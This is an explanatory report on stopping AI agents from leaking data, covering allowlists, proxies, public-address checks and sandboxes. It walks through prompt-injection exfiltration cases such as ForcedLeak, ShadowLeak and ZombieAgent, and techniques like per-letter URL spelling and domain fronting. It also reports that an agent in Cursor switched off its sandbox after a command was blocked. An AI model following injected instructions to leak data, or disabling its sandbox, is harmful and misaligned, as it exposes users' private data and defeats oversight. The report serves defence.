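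The browser enforces only the restrictions that developers set for each kind of request. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode that limits its connections to outside services. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point Research found that the restrictions on ChatGPT's web page previews did not fully cover pop-up windows, which could load content outside those restrictions. OpenAI has since fixed this on its servers.

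Software can also remove links before the answer reaches the browser. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that the assistant blanks out web addresses by default, and an administrator has to add each outside source, such as Google Docs, to a trusted list. This also protects against links that a user might click, which a browser rule for images does not.

A proxy filters requests at the lowest level, whichever program made them. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how the cloud company Vercel runs its proxy outside the sandbox so that code inside can't switch it off. An agent that runs scripts needs this kind of check. The user's browser needs a separate one because its requests never pass through the agent's proxy.

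### One request passes through the check

Suppose the assistant wants to download an invoice that Northgate has linked to, and the list contains the exact name of Northgate's billing site. A complete check would look like this:

```
Requested: billing.northgatepaper.example/invoices/NP-7719

1 parse     host name is billing.northgatepaper.example   done
2 compare   that exact name is on the list                pass
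3 resolve   the name leads to address 203.0.113.20        done
4 address   it is outside the company's network           pass
5 connect   to that same address, encrypted, with a
            certificate valid for the exact name          pass
6 redirect  the site sends the agent on to
            files.otherhost.example: back to step 1       refused
```

Parsing splits the address into parts so that the code compares only the host name, which identifies the server. A program that searched the whole address for "northgatepaper.example" would also accept northgatepaper.example.attacker.example, which belongs to whoever owns attacker.example. It would also accept an address with Northgate's name in the path after the host name. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) avoids both mistakes by extracting the host name and refusing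 the request if that name isn't on the list. The component that opens the connection also has to interpret the address the same way as the code that checks it. Tuttle's list of known ways that sandboxes have leaked includes a host name that two components interpreted differently.

Many products accept wildcards, which can allow more domains than a developer expects. In Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the pattern `*.example.com` matches every name that ends in .example.com, at any depth, but not example.com itself. The pattern `www.*.com` matches www.example.com, but it would also match the www address of any other .com domain, including one an attacker registers. PromptArmor recommends avoiding any wildcard that covers sites where strangers can post content.

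An empty list of allowed domains should block everything, and Vercel's does. Tuttle reports that empty lists elsewhere have had the opposite effect. This can happen when a program applies the restriction only if the list has at least one entry, so a developer who wanted no network access gets full access.

To find the server, the software next looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical network addresses. The lookup can leak data, because a query for a name under the attacker's domain goes to the attacker's name server, and the name can contain the data. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes an Amazon service that runs code for agents and had a setting for no network access. The security company BeyondTrust found that code in this setting could still make DNS queries and use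 them to send data out and receive commands. Amazon called this intended behaviour and told customers who need full isolation to use a different setting or filter their DNS traffic. The software therefore has to check each name against the list of allowed domains before looking it up, and refuse to look up unlisted names.

Whoever controls a domain chooses which IP address it points to, and can choose one inside the company's network. The administration service that TicketOracle's assistant reached was at such an address. The code therefore refuses to connect to internal addresses, even when the domain is permitted. It must also connect to the same address it checked, because a second lookup could return a different one.

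Rules that allow IP addresses can bypass rules that restrict domains. Vercel lets developers permit a range of IP addresses, and code in the sandbox can then connect directly to any server in that range, without a domain name for the firewall to check. Permitting every address opens the whole internet, whatever domains are listed. A policy that lists address ranges but no domains also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted.

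When a program opens an encrypted web connection, it usually gives the site's name in readable form during the initial handshake, so a proxy can compare that name with the list without decrypting anything. The encrypted request also names a host, and the two names may differ. Where one server hosts many sites, a program could get past this check by giving a permitted name in the handshake and requesting a different site inside the connection, a technique called domain fronting. Vercel says that many hosting providers reject such requests but that its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. It recommends permitting narrow host names whose servers don't host anyone else's sites.

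Only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can close the gap completely. Cloudflare's sandboxes support this. Each sandbox gets its own temporary certificate authority, which the code inside trusts, and the private key stays outside the sandbox. The proxy can then read the whole request, check it, and send it on over a new encrypted connection. Vercel also decrypts traffic for domains with special rules, and one such rule overwrites the inner host name with the permitted one.

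### What proof of domain ownership shows

Before adding Northgate's domain to the list, the finance team may want evidence that Northgate controls it. In the usual test, a service gives the applicant a random code, the applicant publishes it in the domain's DNS records, and the service checks that it is there. Only someone who can edit those records can pass. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates for encrypted connections, run a similar test, so a valid certificate is also evidence of control.

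Domain checks can also apply to email. Under the DKIM standard, a domain's owner publishes a public key in the DNS records, and the owner's mail servers sign outgoing messages with the matching private key. Salesforce sends a customer's email only if the customer's domain has an active DKIM key or a verified entry in a list of authorised domains.

These tests prove that somebody controlled the domain at the time of the test. They don't show that this person is honest or that the domain belongs to the company it resembles. A fraudster can register northgate-paper.example, with a hyphen, pass the DNS test and obtain a valid certificate. The tests also don't show who wrote a particular page, since many sites publish what their users upload. A signed email about new bank details has similar limits, so a company that receives one still needs to phone the supplier.

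The date of the test matters as well, because domains expire and change hands.

### Approvals that went out of date

The clearest example is ForcedLeak, an attack that the security company Noma demonstrated in 2025 on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Salesforce customers often put a public form on their websites to collect enquiries. Noma hid instructions in the form's description field, which stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. The agent then answered the employee's question and added an image whose URL contained other customers' email addresses.

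Salesforce had a Content Security Policy that should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but Willison explains that the policy still allowed a domain that had expired. Noma's researchers bought the domain, for about five dollars according to O'Reilly. Because the policy allowed it, the browser sent the data to their server, where it appeared in the logs. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without a way past the policy.

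According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing a new restriction on September 8, before the public announcement on September 25. Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and added a check that stops its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025).

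The new check covers more than the browser's rules did, but it also depends on a list. If someone copied the expired domain into the new list, the attack would work again. A company therefore needs to remove entries it no longer uses, check when the remaining domains expire, and keep its own domains registered as long as they are on any list.

An approval can also go out of date when the software that received it changes. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines. When a request goes to an approved destination, a proxy outside the virtual machine adds the user's API keys, which identify the user to outside services. A researcher at Endor Labs found that if the maker of a third-party add-on changed it after approval, the keys could go to new destinations without a new request for permission. Docker's patch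 of November 30, 2026 limits each key to its approved destinations. PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread misuse.

### Permitted servers that pass requests on

Checking only the first address is not enough, because a site can redirect a request to another address, and many legitimate sites have pages that forward visitors anywhere. OpenAI warns that an attacker can start a link on a trusted domain and use such a page to send the data to their own site. In *Silent Egress*, data left in 89% of runs when the agent reached pages through redirects and in 88% when it reached them directly. In step 6 of the check, the software therefore follows each redirect itself and treats the new address as a new request, instead of letting a library follow redirects automatically.

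That works because the agent's own software makes the second request, but sometimes the permitted server makes it instead. In June 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported a flaw in a package for hosting websites on its platform. The package gave each site a service meant for handling images, but anyone could make it fetch content from any outside address and serve it as if it came from the site itself. A proxy in front of an agent would receive only the request to that site, because the site's own server made the onward request. Cloudflare restricted the service to images on its platform, released a corrected package, and advised site owners who load outside images to specify which addresses to accept.

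In October 2026, the AI security startup AIR found a similar problem in Vercel's sandbox firewall (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). AIR showed that an agent could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server, and that processing the certificate could make that server contact an attacker's server. This would leak information even though the sandbox never connected to an unapproved destination. Step 5 of the check uses a certificate to confirm the server's identity, but here the agent supplied the certificate, and the designers had not anticipated that it could carry data.

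AIR said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel had not responded to Smalley's request for comment when the article appeared. AIR knew of no real attack that used the flaw but couldn't rule one out. A proxy that ended the encrypted connection itself and opened a new one would probably not pass on the agent's certificate, but it would have to decrypt all the traffic to that server.

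Vercel had invited attacks on the same firewall two months earlier. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week contest with $1 million available, in which defeating the firewall was one of the goals. AIR believes the flaw is longstanding. If so, it existed during the contest, which would show that even a well-funded public test can miss a way out.

In July 2026, according to GitLab (2026), OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through an internal service that their allowlist permitted.

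### What each entry on the list grants

Data can leak through a permitted service that has no security flaw if attackers can use the service too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine whose proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models. The product needs that connection to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain both hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

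Every step of the earlier check would have passed, since the domain name was right, the certificate was genuine and nobody had redirected anything. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a grant of capabilities. Permitting a domain permits every function reachable through it. In this case, permitting the API also permitted uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

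Anthropic fixed this by adding a second check inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to the API and passes on only requests with the session token that the machine received at the start, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses, which solves the relay problem for the API. The check runs in the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. Anthropic says that the hypervisor and other widely used isolation software have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was the proxy it wrote itself.

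Reading a list this way changes the review. For each entry, the developer has to ask what else a stranger could do with that service, and whether a narrower rule would still allow the work. For the accounts-payable assistant, the answers might be:

| Entry | Needed for | Also permits | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider's API | Running the assistant | Uploads to another customer's account | Accept only the company's own key |
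| A cloud storage service | Collecting invoice files | Writing to storage that a stranger rents | Permit only the company's storage, for reading |
| A registry of software packages | Installing tools for scripts | Any other function that the registry offers | Open during setup, then close |
| A supplier's billing site | Downloading invoices | Sending text that the supplier can read | Permit only the pages that hold invoices |

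Rules like these also require decryption, because the proxy has to read the whole request, including the path and the key. The rules must reject any request that none of them matches. Vercel lets developers write rules for particular paths on a permitted domain, but a request that matches none of them still goes through unchanged, so a developer who wants to restrict the domain to one path has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

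Vercel and Cloudflare can both keep an API key outside the sandbox and add it to requests as they leave, so hostile code in the sandbox can't copy it. Vercel can also replace any key that a request already contains. If a developer applied that rule to every request, an upload with an attacker's key would go to the developer's own account instead, though requests to any path the rule didn't cover would keep the attacker's key.

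Developers can also limit how long an entry lasts. Cloudflare's example opens the network to two domains while the sandbox installs software, then blocks all web traffic before the task begins. This suits a script that cleans up a spreadsheet, because it needs no network once its tools are installed. It helps less with an agent that must call a service throughout its work, such as the model provider's API in Anthropic's case.

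### The cost of a strict list

Someone has to maintain these entries. The finance team could list its regular suppliers' billing sites, but it would have to add an entry for each new supplier. Some suppliers would also use shared invoicing services where an attacker can open an account. The list would then have to permit particular pages or accounts, because Northgate's invoices and a fraudster's could come from the same domain.

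A strict list of allowed domains is hardly practical for an assistant that browses the whole web. OpenAI notes that people visit many sites beyond the well-known ones, and that frequent warnings can teach them to click through without thinking. Lan and colleagues add that users usually can't judge a request that an attacker presents as a routine connection test. So for automatic fetches, OpenAI checks whether the exact address is already public, rather than whether the domain seems trustworthy.

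## Checking whether an exact web address is already public

An address that was on the open web before a conversation began can't contain anything private from that conversation. OpenAI based its test on this fact and published it in January 2026 in a post for users and a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

### How the software decides

1. The agent tries to load an address, for example to open an article or to show an image in its answer.
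2. Software looks for that exact address in an index built by a crawler, a program that visits public pages and records the addresses it finds, as a search engine does. OpenAI says this crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
3. If the index contains the address, the agent loads it without asking anyone.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The page then loads only if the user opens it.

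Suppose the hostile invoice gets the assistant to request an address on the attacker's site with the supplier list added at the end. The crawler may have recorded the attacker's home page, but it hasn't recorded the address containing the list, so the check blocks the request. Encoding the list first doesn't help, because the crawler hasn't recorded the encoded address either.

This check works only if the crawler stays separate from users. If the index also collected addresses from chats, an address containing somebody's data could enter it, and the software would accept that address the next time.

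The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who has tested ChatGPT's protections since 2023, describes an exception to this check in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red. As he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address in the user's message for the rest of that chat. This is convenient, but it weakens the check when the user has pasted in a stranger's text.

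The test suits an assistant that reads news and documentation better than one that collects invoices. Suppliers often give each customer a private link that no crawler should have found, so a clerk would have to approve many genuine downloads and might stop reading the warnings. The finance team could allowlist its regular suppliers and use the public-address test for other sites.

### How attackers got past earlier checks

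Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that a prompt injection could make ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's data. He reported the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Microsoft fixed it in May with a browser rule on images. OpenAI's first fix came in December, when ChatGPT's web page began sending image addresses to a service called url_safe before loading them. OpenAI did not explain how the service decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger describes trying a separate image address for each letter and digit in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Nine of the 36 addresses passed the check, so hostile text could still make ChatGPT send those characters one at a time.

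ChatGPT's browsing tool instead opened an address only if it appeared in the prompt. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, got around this rule by hiding a list of addresses, one for each age range, in a block of code, with a request to open the one that matched the user's age. ChatGPT opened an address from the list without changing it, and the choice revealed the user's age range. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme classed his report as not applicable.

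OpenAI improved url_safe in April 2025, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* by the security company Tenable, and Rehberger noticed further restrictions around August. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) found that url_safe still relied partly on the domain's reputation and always accepted bing.com, including the links Bing uses to forward people to its search results. Tenable got Bing to index a test page for each letter, so ChatGPT could spell out a word by displaying the matching Bing links in order.

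The security company Radware reported two more attacks that year. OpenAI later used the restructuring email from one of them, *ShadowLeak*, as its example of social engineering. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses for several minutes and writes a report. The email got the agent to find an employee's name and address in the user's inbox, encode them and request a web address containing them. Radware reports that its final version worked every time, a higher rate than OpenAI gives. Deep Research made these requests from OpenAI's servers, outside the employer's network controls, and Radware found no restriction comparable to url_safe on where they could go.

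OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its protection, now called Safe Url, covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, which previously lacked it. Radware's timeline doesn't show whether adding this protection was the August fix.

By September, ChatGPT refused to add data to an address and would open only addresses it had received in full. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this rule with an email containing ready-made addresses for every letter and digit and for a space. When ChatGPT read the inbox, it spelled out private data by opening the matching addresses one after another. Radware reported the attack on September 26, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

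Radware doesn't describe that repair either, but the attack shows why the older rule was too weak. The rule ensured that the model had not altered an address, but the attacker had written the address. Under the public-address test, the attacker also has to get every address into the index beforehand, and so can't invent new ones during an attack.

Anthropic closed a similar gap in 2026. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's page-fetching tool accepted exact addresses typed by the user, returned by its search tool or linked from a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose pages led Claude through a series of links, letter by letter, and learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This prevents attackers from supplying new addresses through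 their pages, but it also stops Claude from following an article's link to its source unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it.

### How much a choice between public addresses reveals

The public-address test makes this kind of leak harder but doesn't prevent it, and according to Rehberger, OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. A fair-sized blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit, and a determined attacker could prepare thousands.

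The most that can leave through these choices is easy to calculate. Suppose the attacker has n recorded addresses and the agent makes k fetches. Each fetch is a choice among n addresses, so there are n^k possible sequences. A choice among N possibilities conveys log2(N) bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question, so the limit is

k × log2(n) bits.

If an agent can choose among 36 addresses, each fetch conveys at most about 5.2 bits. A 20-character password of random lower-case letters and digits contains about 103 bits (20 × 5.17), so the agent would need 20 fetches to send it. Doubling the number of addresses adds only one bit per fetch.

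| Recorded addresses | Most bits per fetch | Fetches needed for the 103-bit password |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 104 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6 |

A limit on the number of fetches therefore protects more than a limit on the number of addresses. With 1,000 addresses and five fetches, at most about 50 bits can leak. The attacker would learn half of the password and still have more than 10^16 possibilities left to try for the rest.

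Fifty bits is still enough to leak some secrets. A British sort code and account number together have 14 digits, or about 47 bits, so five fetches could reveal a supplier's bank details. If the full supplier list held 500 entries of 30 letters and digits each, sending it uncompressed through 1,000 addresses would take nearly 8,000 fetches, which the user or the operator should notice.

These figures are upper limits on what the choice and order of addresses can reveal. A real model makes mistakes, as eBay's small test agent did when it had to split a secret into four pieces. But the formula leaves out the timing of the fetches, which an attacker could also use as a signal.

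### Caching and limits on repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two additions to make the remaining leak harder to use. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and use it instead of contacting the site again, or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Either would disrupt the simplest version of the attack, because leaking a password with two identical letters requires opening the same address twice.

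Neither addition lowers the limit by much if the attacker plans for it. When each address works only once, 36 addresses and 20 fetches allow 36 × 35 × … × 17 sequences, which is about 94 bits instead of 103. Radware's attackers could also avoid repeats, because they had prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text to keep the characters in order. For a 20-character password, the rule against repeats therefore makes the attacker index 720 pages instead of 36.

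ChatGPT may already have had some protection of this kind. Schwartzman found in 2024 that it wouldn't open the same address twice, probably because of caching, and Tenable saw signs of a cache in 2025. When Rehberger made his proposals, he had not checked whether OpenAI had already adopted them.

Both proposals have drawbacks. An agent that uses a copy from five minutes ago may report an old delivery status, and one that can't return to a page can't check whether a payment has gone through or retry after an error. The protection also lasts only as long as the copy or the session. Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that repeated the theft whenever the user sent a message, even in a new chat, so an attacker could collect a long secret piece by piece.

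The same problem affects a limit on fetches. Schwartzman found that ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. But ten fetches, each chosen from 1,000 addresses, can convey almost 100 bits, and the count resets with each prompt. A daily limit would be safer but would interrupt legitimate research that needs dozens of pages.

Using only stored copies closes this channel, because the attacker's server receives no request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that browsing in this optional mode uses cached pages and sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. However, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be stale or missing, and the setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode. OpenAI intends it for people who handle sensitive data.

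### Features that leave the check out

A check protects only the features that use it. In 2023, url_safe ran only when ChatGPT's web page called it, so the iPhone app still displayed images that the web page blocked. ShadowLeak exploited the same kind of omission two years later. Rehberger, who says he has often seen this problem in his own work, warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the new check when they build the next feature. One remedy is to send every outgoing request through a single service that applies the check, so that new features are protected even if their developers forget about it.

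That remedy works only inside the company's own systems. PromptArmor points out that people increasingly talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. If hostile text gets the agent to write an address containing private data, the app's link preview requests that address without using the agent's browsing tool. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, which people often use this way, was exposed by default on Telegram. The developer has to turn off previews or check the links before sending the message.

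Outside tests give some evidence that ChatGPT's protections work as a whole. In 48 valid trials for *The Framing Gap* (2026), ChatGPT never leaked the secret, while a model reached through the programming interface leaked it up to 100% of the time. The researchers couldn't look inside the product, so the reason may be the address check, the model's training or something else. If the trials were independent, the results are also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

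### Hostile pages and other ways out

OpenAI claims only that the test stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. The crawler records that a page exists without checking whether its content can be trusted. Tenable got its own pages containing hostile instructions into ChatGPT's search results, where a user could reach them by asking an ordinary question. A public page can therefore still cause the accounts-payable assistant to change Northgate's bank details.

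Data can also leave through tools that don't fetch addresses for the agent. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The user already had access to the data in those messages, but displaying them in the inbox could load images from an attacker's server. Scripts that an agent runs also bypass a check in the browsing tool, and even Lockdown Mode leaves network access unchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

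## Confining the code and files an agent can reach

A script bypasses the checks in an agent's tools because it doesn't use those tools. When the accounts-payable assistant runs a script on a supplier's spreadsheet, the agent's software can inspect the command before it starts. After that, the script can open files, start other programs and make network connections. A sandbox is meant to limit what the script can reach, even if an attacker chose every line.

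### What a sandbox enforces

To read a disk or send network data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Normally the kernel checks only what the user may do, so a script that a clerk starts can open every file the clerk can open. A sandbox adds narrower rules for that script.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system should enforce these rules. Software that checks tool calls loses control once a command starts another program, and attackers often use a permitted program to start a restricted one. Operating system rules cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

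The text of a command also does not reliably show what the command will do. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Pillar found in four coding agents. One of them, OpenAI's Codex, treated a Git command as safe because its name suggested that it only displayed information, but with certain arguments the command could do more. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

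A sandbox has to limit both files and network connections, because a gap in one undoes the other. With file limits alone, a hijacked script can send out anything it can read, including the supplier spreadsheet, which it must read to do its job. With network limits alone, the script can change a file outside its folder, such as one that the clerk's computer runs automatically at the next login. That file then runs outside the sandbox and can send the data. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives this as the reason Claude Code has both limits, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns developers that an exception to one limit can cancel the other.

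### What separates the code from the host

Sandboxes differ mainly in what stands between the code and the host, the computer that runs it.

The lightest kind of sandbox applies operating-system rules to a process. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt system attaches a profile to the process, and the kernel checks each operation against it. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts the process with its own view of the computer, and the developer chooses which folders the process can see and which it can change. Another Linux feature, seccomp, filters the process's system calls. Claude Code can use it to block connections to other programs on the same machine. In all these cases the process still runs on the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let it escape.

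Containers, such as Docker containers, use similar Linux features to give a program its own files, process list and network. They also share the host's kernel. Anthropic says their strength depends on how the developer sets them up.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. It intercepts the system calls made by code in a container and handles most of them without involving the real kernel. An attacker would first need to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the kernel behind it.

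A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate the virtual machine from the host, so a bug in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the hypervisor and the code that simulates disks, network cards and other devices. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, leaves out unneeded devices so there is less code to attack.

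The reported overhead of isolation is mostly small. Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, according to Anthropic. *AgentBound* (2025) ran the small programs that supply an agent's tools inside containers. Starting them took roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds longer on macOS and up to 400 on Debian Linux, with little overhead afterwards. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. Users would hardly notice the difference because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

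These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also leave out some of the time a user waits. AgentBound's measurements, for instance, excluded package downloads. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to supplying the libraries and data a script needs. For example, a spreadsheet script may use pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and a sandbox without pandas has to fetch it first. Readie prepares packages in advance in learned start-up snapshots, and its evaluation on 15,000 scripts found shorter start-up and total times.

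Isolation adds relatively more overhead when a script runs briefly. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines suit long-running services but need too much set-up for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. The paper's system builds on Linux's process rules and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds.

Some programs also stop working inside a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five products that run agents in small virtual machines on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of what a user can do inside the virtual machine, and the other three passed 12. According to the paper, these results should not be generalised, but such failures give developers a reason to turn the sandbox off.

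### One script passes through the sandbox

The finance team's script matches September's payments to invoices and fetches exchange rates from the bank, whose service requires a key. Suppose hostile text in a supplier's spreadsheet has also got the model to add some lines of the attacker's choosing. A strict sandbox would produce these results:

```
Command: python match_payments.py

1 start     kernel applies the rules, then runs the script
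2 read      september/payments.xlsx                  allowed
3 write     september/matched.xlsx                   allowed
4 read      the clerk's saved cloud keys             refused
5 write     a start-up file in the clerk's home      refused
6 connect   directly to the attacker's server        refused
7 connect   to that server, through the proxy        refused
8 connect   to rates.bank.example, through the proxy allowed;
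            the proxy adds the bank's key
```

The rules from step 1 also cover any program the script starts. Steps 2 and 3 succeed because both files are in the script's working folder.

Step 4 depends on the configuration. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder but read almost any file on the computer, including those where cloud and remote-login keys are usually stored. To block access to the keys, an administrator has to add the folders that contain them to a deny list.

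Even that doesn't protect a key stored in an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it. Claude Code passes these variables to the programs it starts by default, though it has an option to remove Anthropic's and the cloud providers' keys. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* starts the whole agent through a small program that first removes any variable resembling a credential.

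Step 6 fails because the script has no network connection of its own. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a separate network space whose only way out is a channel to a proxy outside the sandbox, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. In step 7 the proxy checks the domain against its list. This check has the weaknesses of any domain list. For example, data can leave through a permitted service, as it did through Anthropic's Files API. Claude Code's built-in proxy also doesn't decrypt traffic, so a program might use domain fronting to reach an unlisted site.

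In step 8, the proxy adds the bank's key to the outgoing request, so a hijacked script can't copy the key. Vercel's and Cloudflare's proxies can do this. If the request is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt it first. The developer can avoid that by giving the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox, fetches the rates and returns only the result.

Keeping the key outside doesn't stop a hijacked script from using it while the script runs, because the proxy would add the key to harmful requests too. So the proxy also has to check what each request does. Anthropic does this for Git in the web version of Claude Code. The Git program in the sandbox holds a restricted credential made for Anthropic's proxy. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request, for example that the change goes only to the permitted branch, before attaching the real GitHub token. For the bank, the equivalent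 would be a rule that accepts only requests for exchange rates.

These refusals protect the clerk only if they are hard to undo. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may ask the user to let it run the command outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has turned this option off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports a test in which the agent in the coding tool Cursor switched off the sandbox after a command was blocked and tried again, although the hostile web page contained no instruction to do so. A clerk can't judge requests to run commands outside the sandbox, so the finance team should turn off both exceptions in Claude Code.

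### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic used a different kind of separation in each of its first three agent products and compares them by blast radius, cost and reliance on the user.

| Product | Where its code runs | Blast radius | Cost of isolation | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | In a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session | That container | Starting a container | Nothing |
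| Claude Code, for developers | On the developer's computer, under Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The project folder | Very little delay | Understand shell commands |
| Claude Cowork, for office work (original design) | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user shares | Starting a full virtual machine | Choose the folder |

The chat service puts the user's computer at the least risk because none of its code runs there. It is also the least capable, since the agent can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Most of Anthropic's security work on it before launch was conventional, such as protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

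Claude Code can't work that way, because developers want it to edit projects on their own machines. It originally asked for approval before every write, command and network connection, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue. By setting fixed boundaries, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

This figure measures interruptions among Anthropic's own staff, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts probably help security, because people refuse dangerous commands much less often late in a long session. But the table slightly understates Claude Code's blast radius. A hijacked command can change only the project folder, but the default rules let it read far more, and it could send what it reads to any site on the list.

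A sandboxed agent still needs supervision. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. Anthropic expects problems to become harder to notice as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

In Cowork's original design, the agent ran inside the virtual machine along with the code it wrote, and no program outside could grant it an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a user's careless click can get a command to run without the sandbox.

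The stricter design was fragile because Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages now depend on checks in the application. NVIDIA calls such checks insufficient for agents that run arbitrary code, but a tool with one known function is much easier to check than a script.

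Most of Cowork has since moved off the user's computer. Sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and the virtual machine remains for existing desktop installations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that the newest version, which merges Cowork with chat, has no local option. A proxy outside the cloud sandbox enforces the network list, and the only tokens in the sandbox expire within hours.

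A cloud session can still reach the user's computer while the desktop app is open, through the folders the user has connected, local tools and the browser. Any file the session opens goes to Anthropic's servers, which a finance team might not want for its bank records.

The finance team needs the always-on boundary that Anthropic recommends for office workers. The assistant's scripts work on copies of a few spreadsheets and don't need the clerk's computer, so a temporary container or virtual machine on a server would suit them better than Claude Code's design.

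### NVIDIA's recommended controls

NVIDIA's guidance comes from its AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them. Based on its experience, the team considers three controls for coding agents mandatory and recommends several others. The table compares most of them with the defaults of Claude Code's sandbox.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Claude Code's sandbox by default |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good places | Mandatory | Blocks each new domain until the user approves it |
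| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Blocks it |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Allows most of it, including credential files |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Shares the host's kernel |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Remembers a domain once the user has approved it |
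| Keep secrets out and supply them only when needed | Recommended | Passes on environment variables, including any keys |
| Sandbox the whole development tool and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers shell commands and the programs they start |

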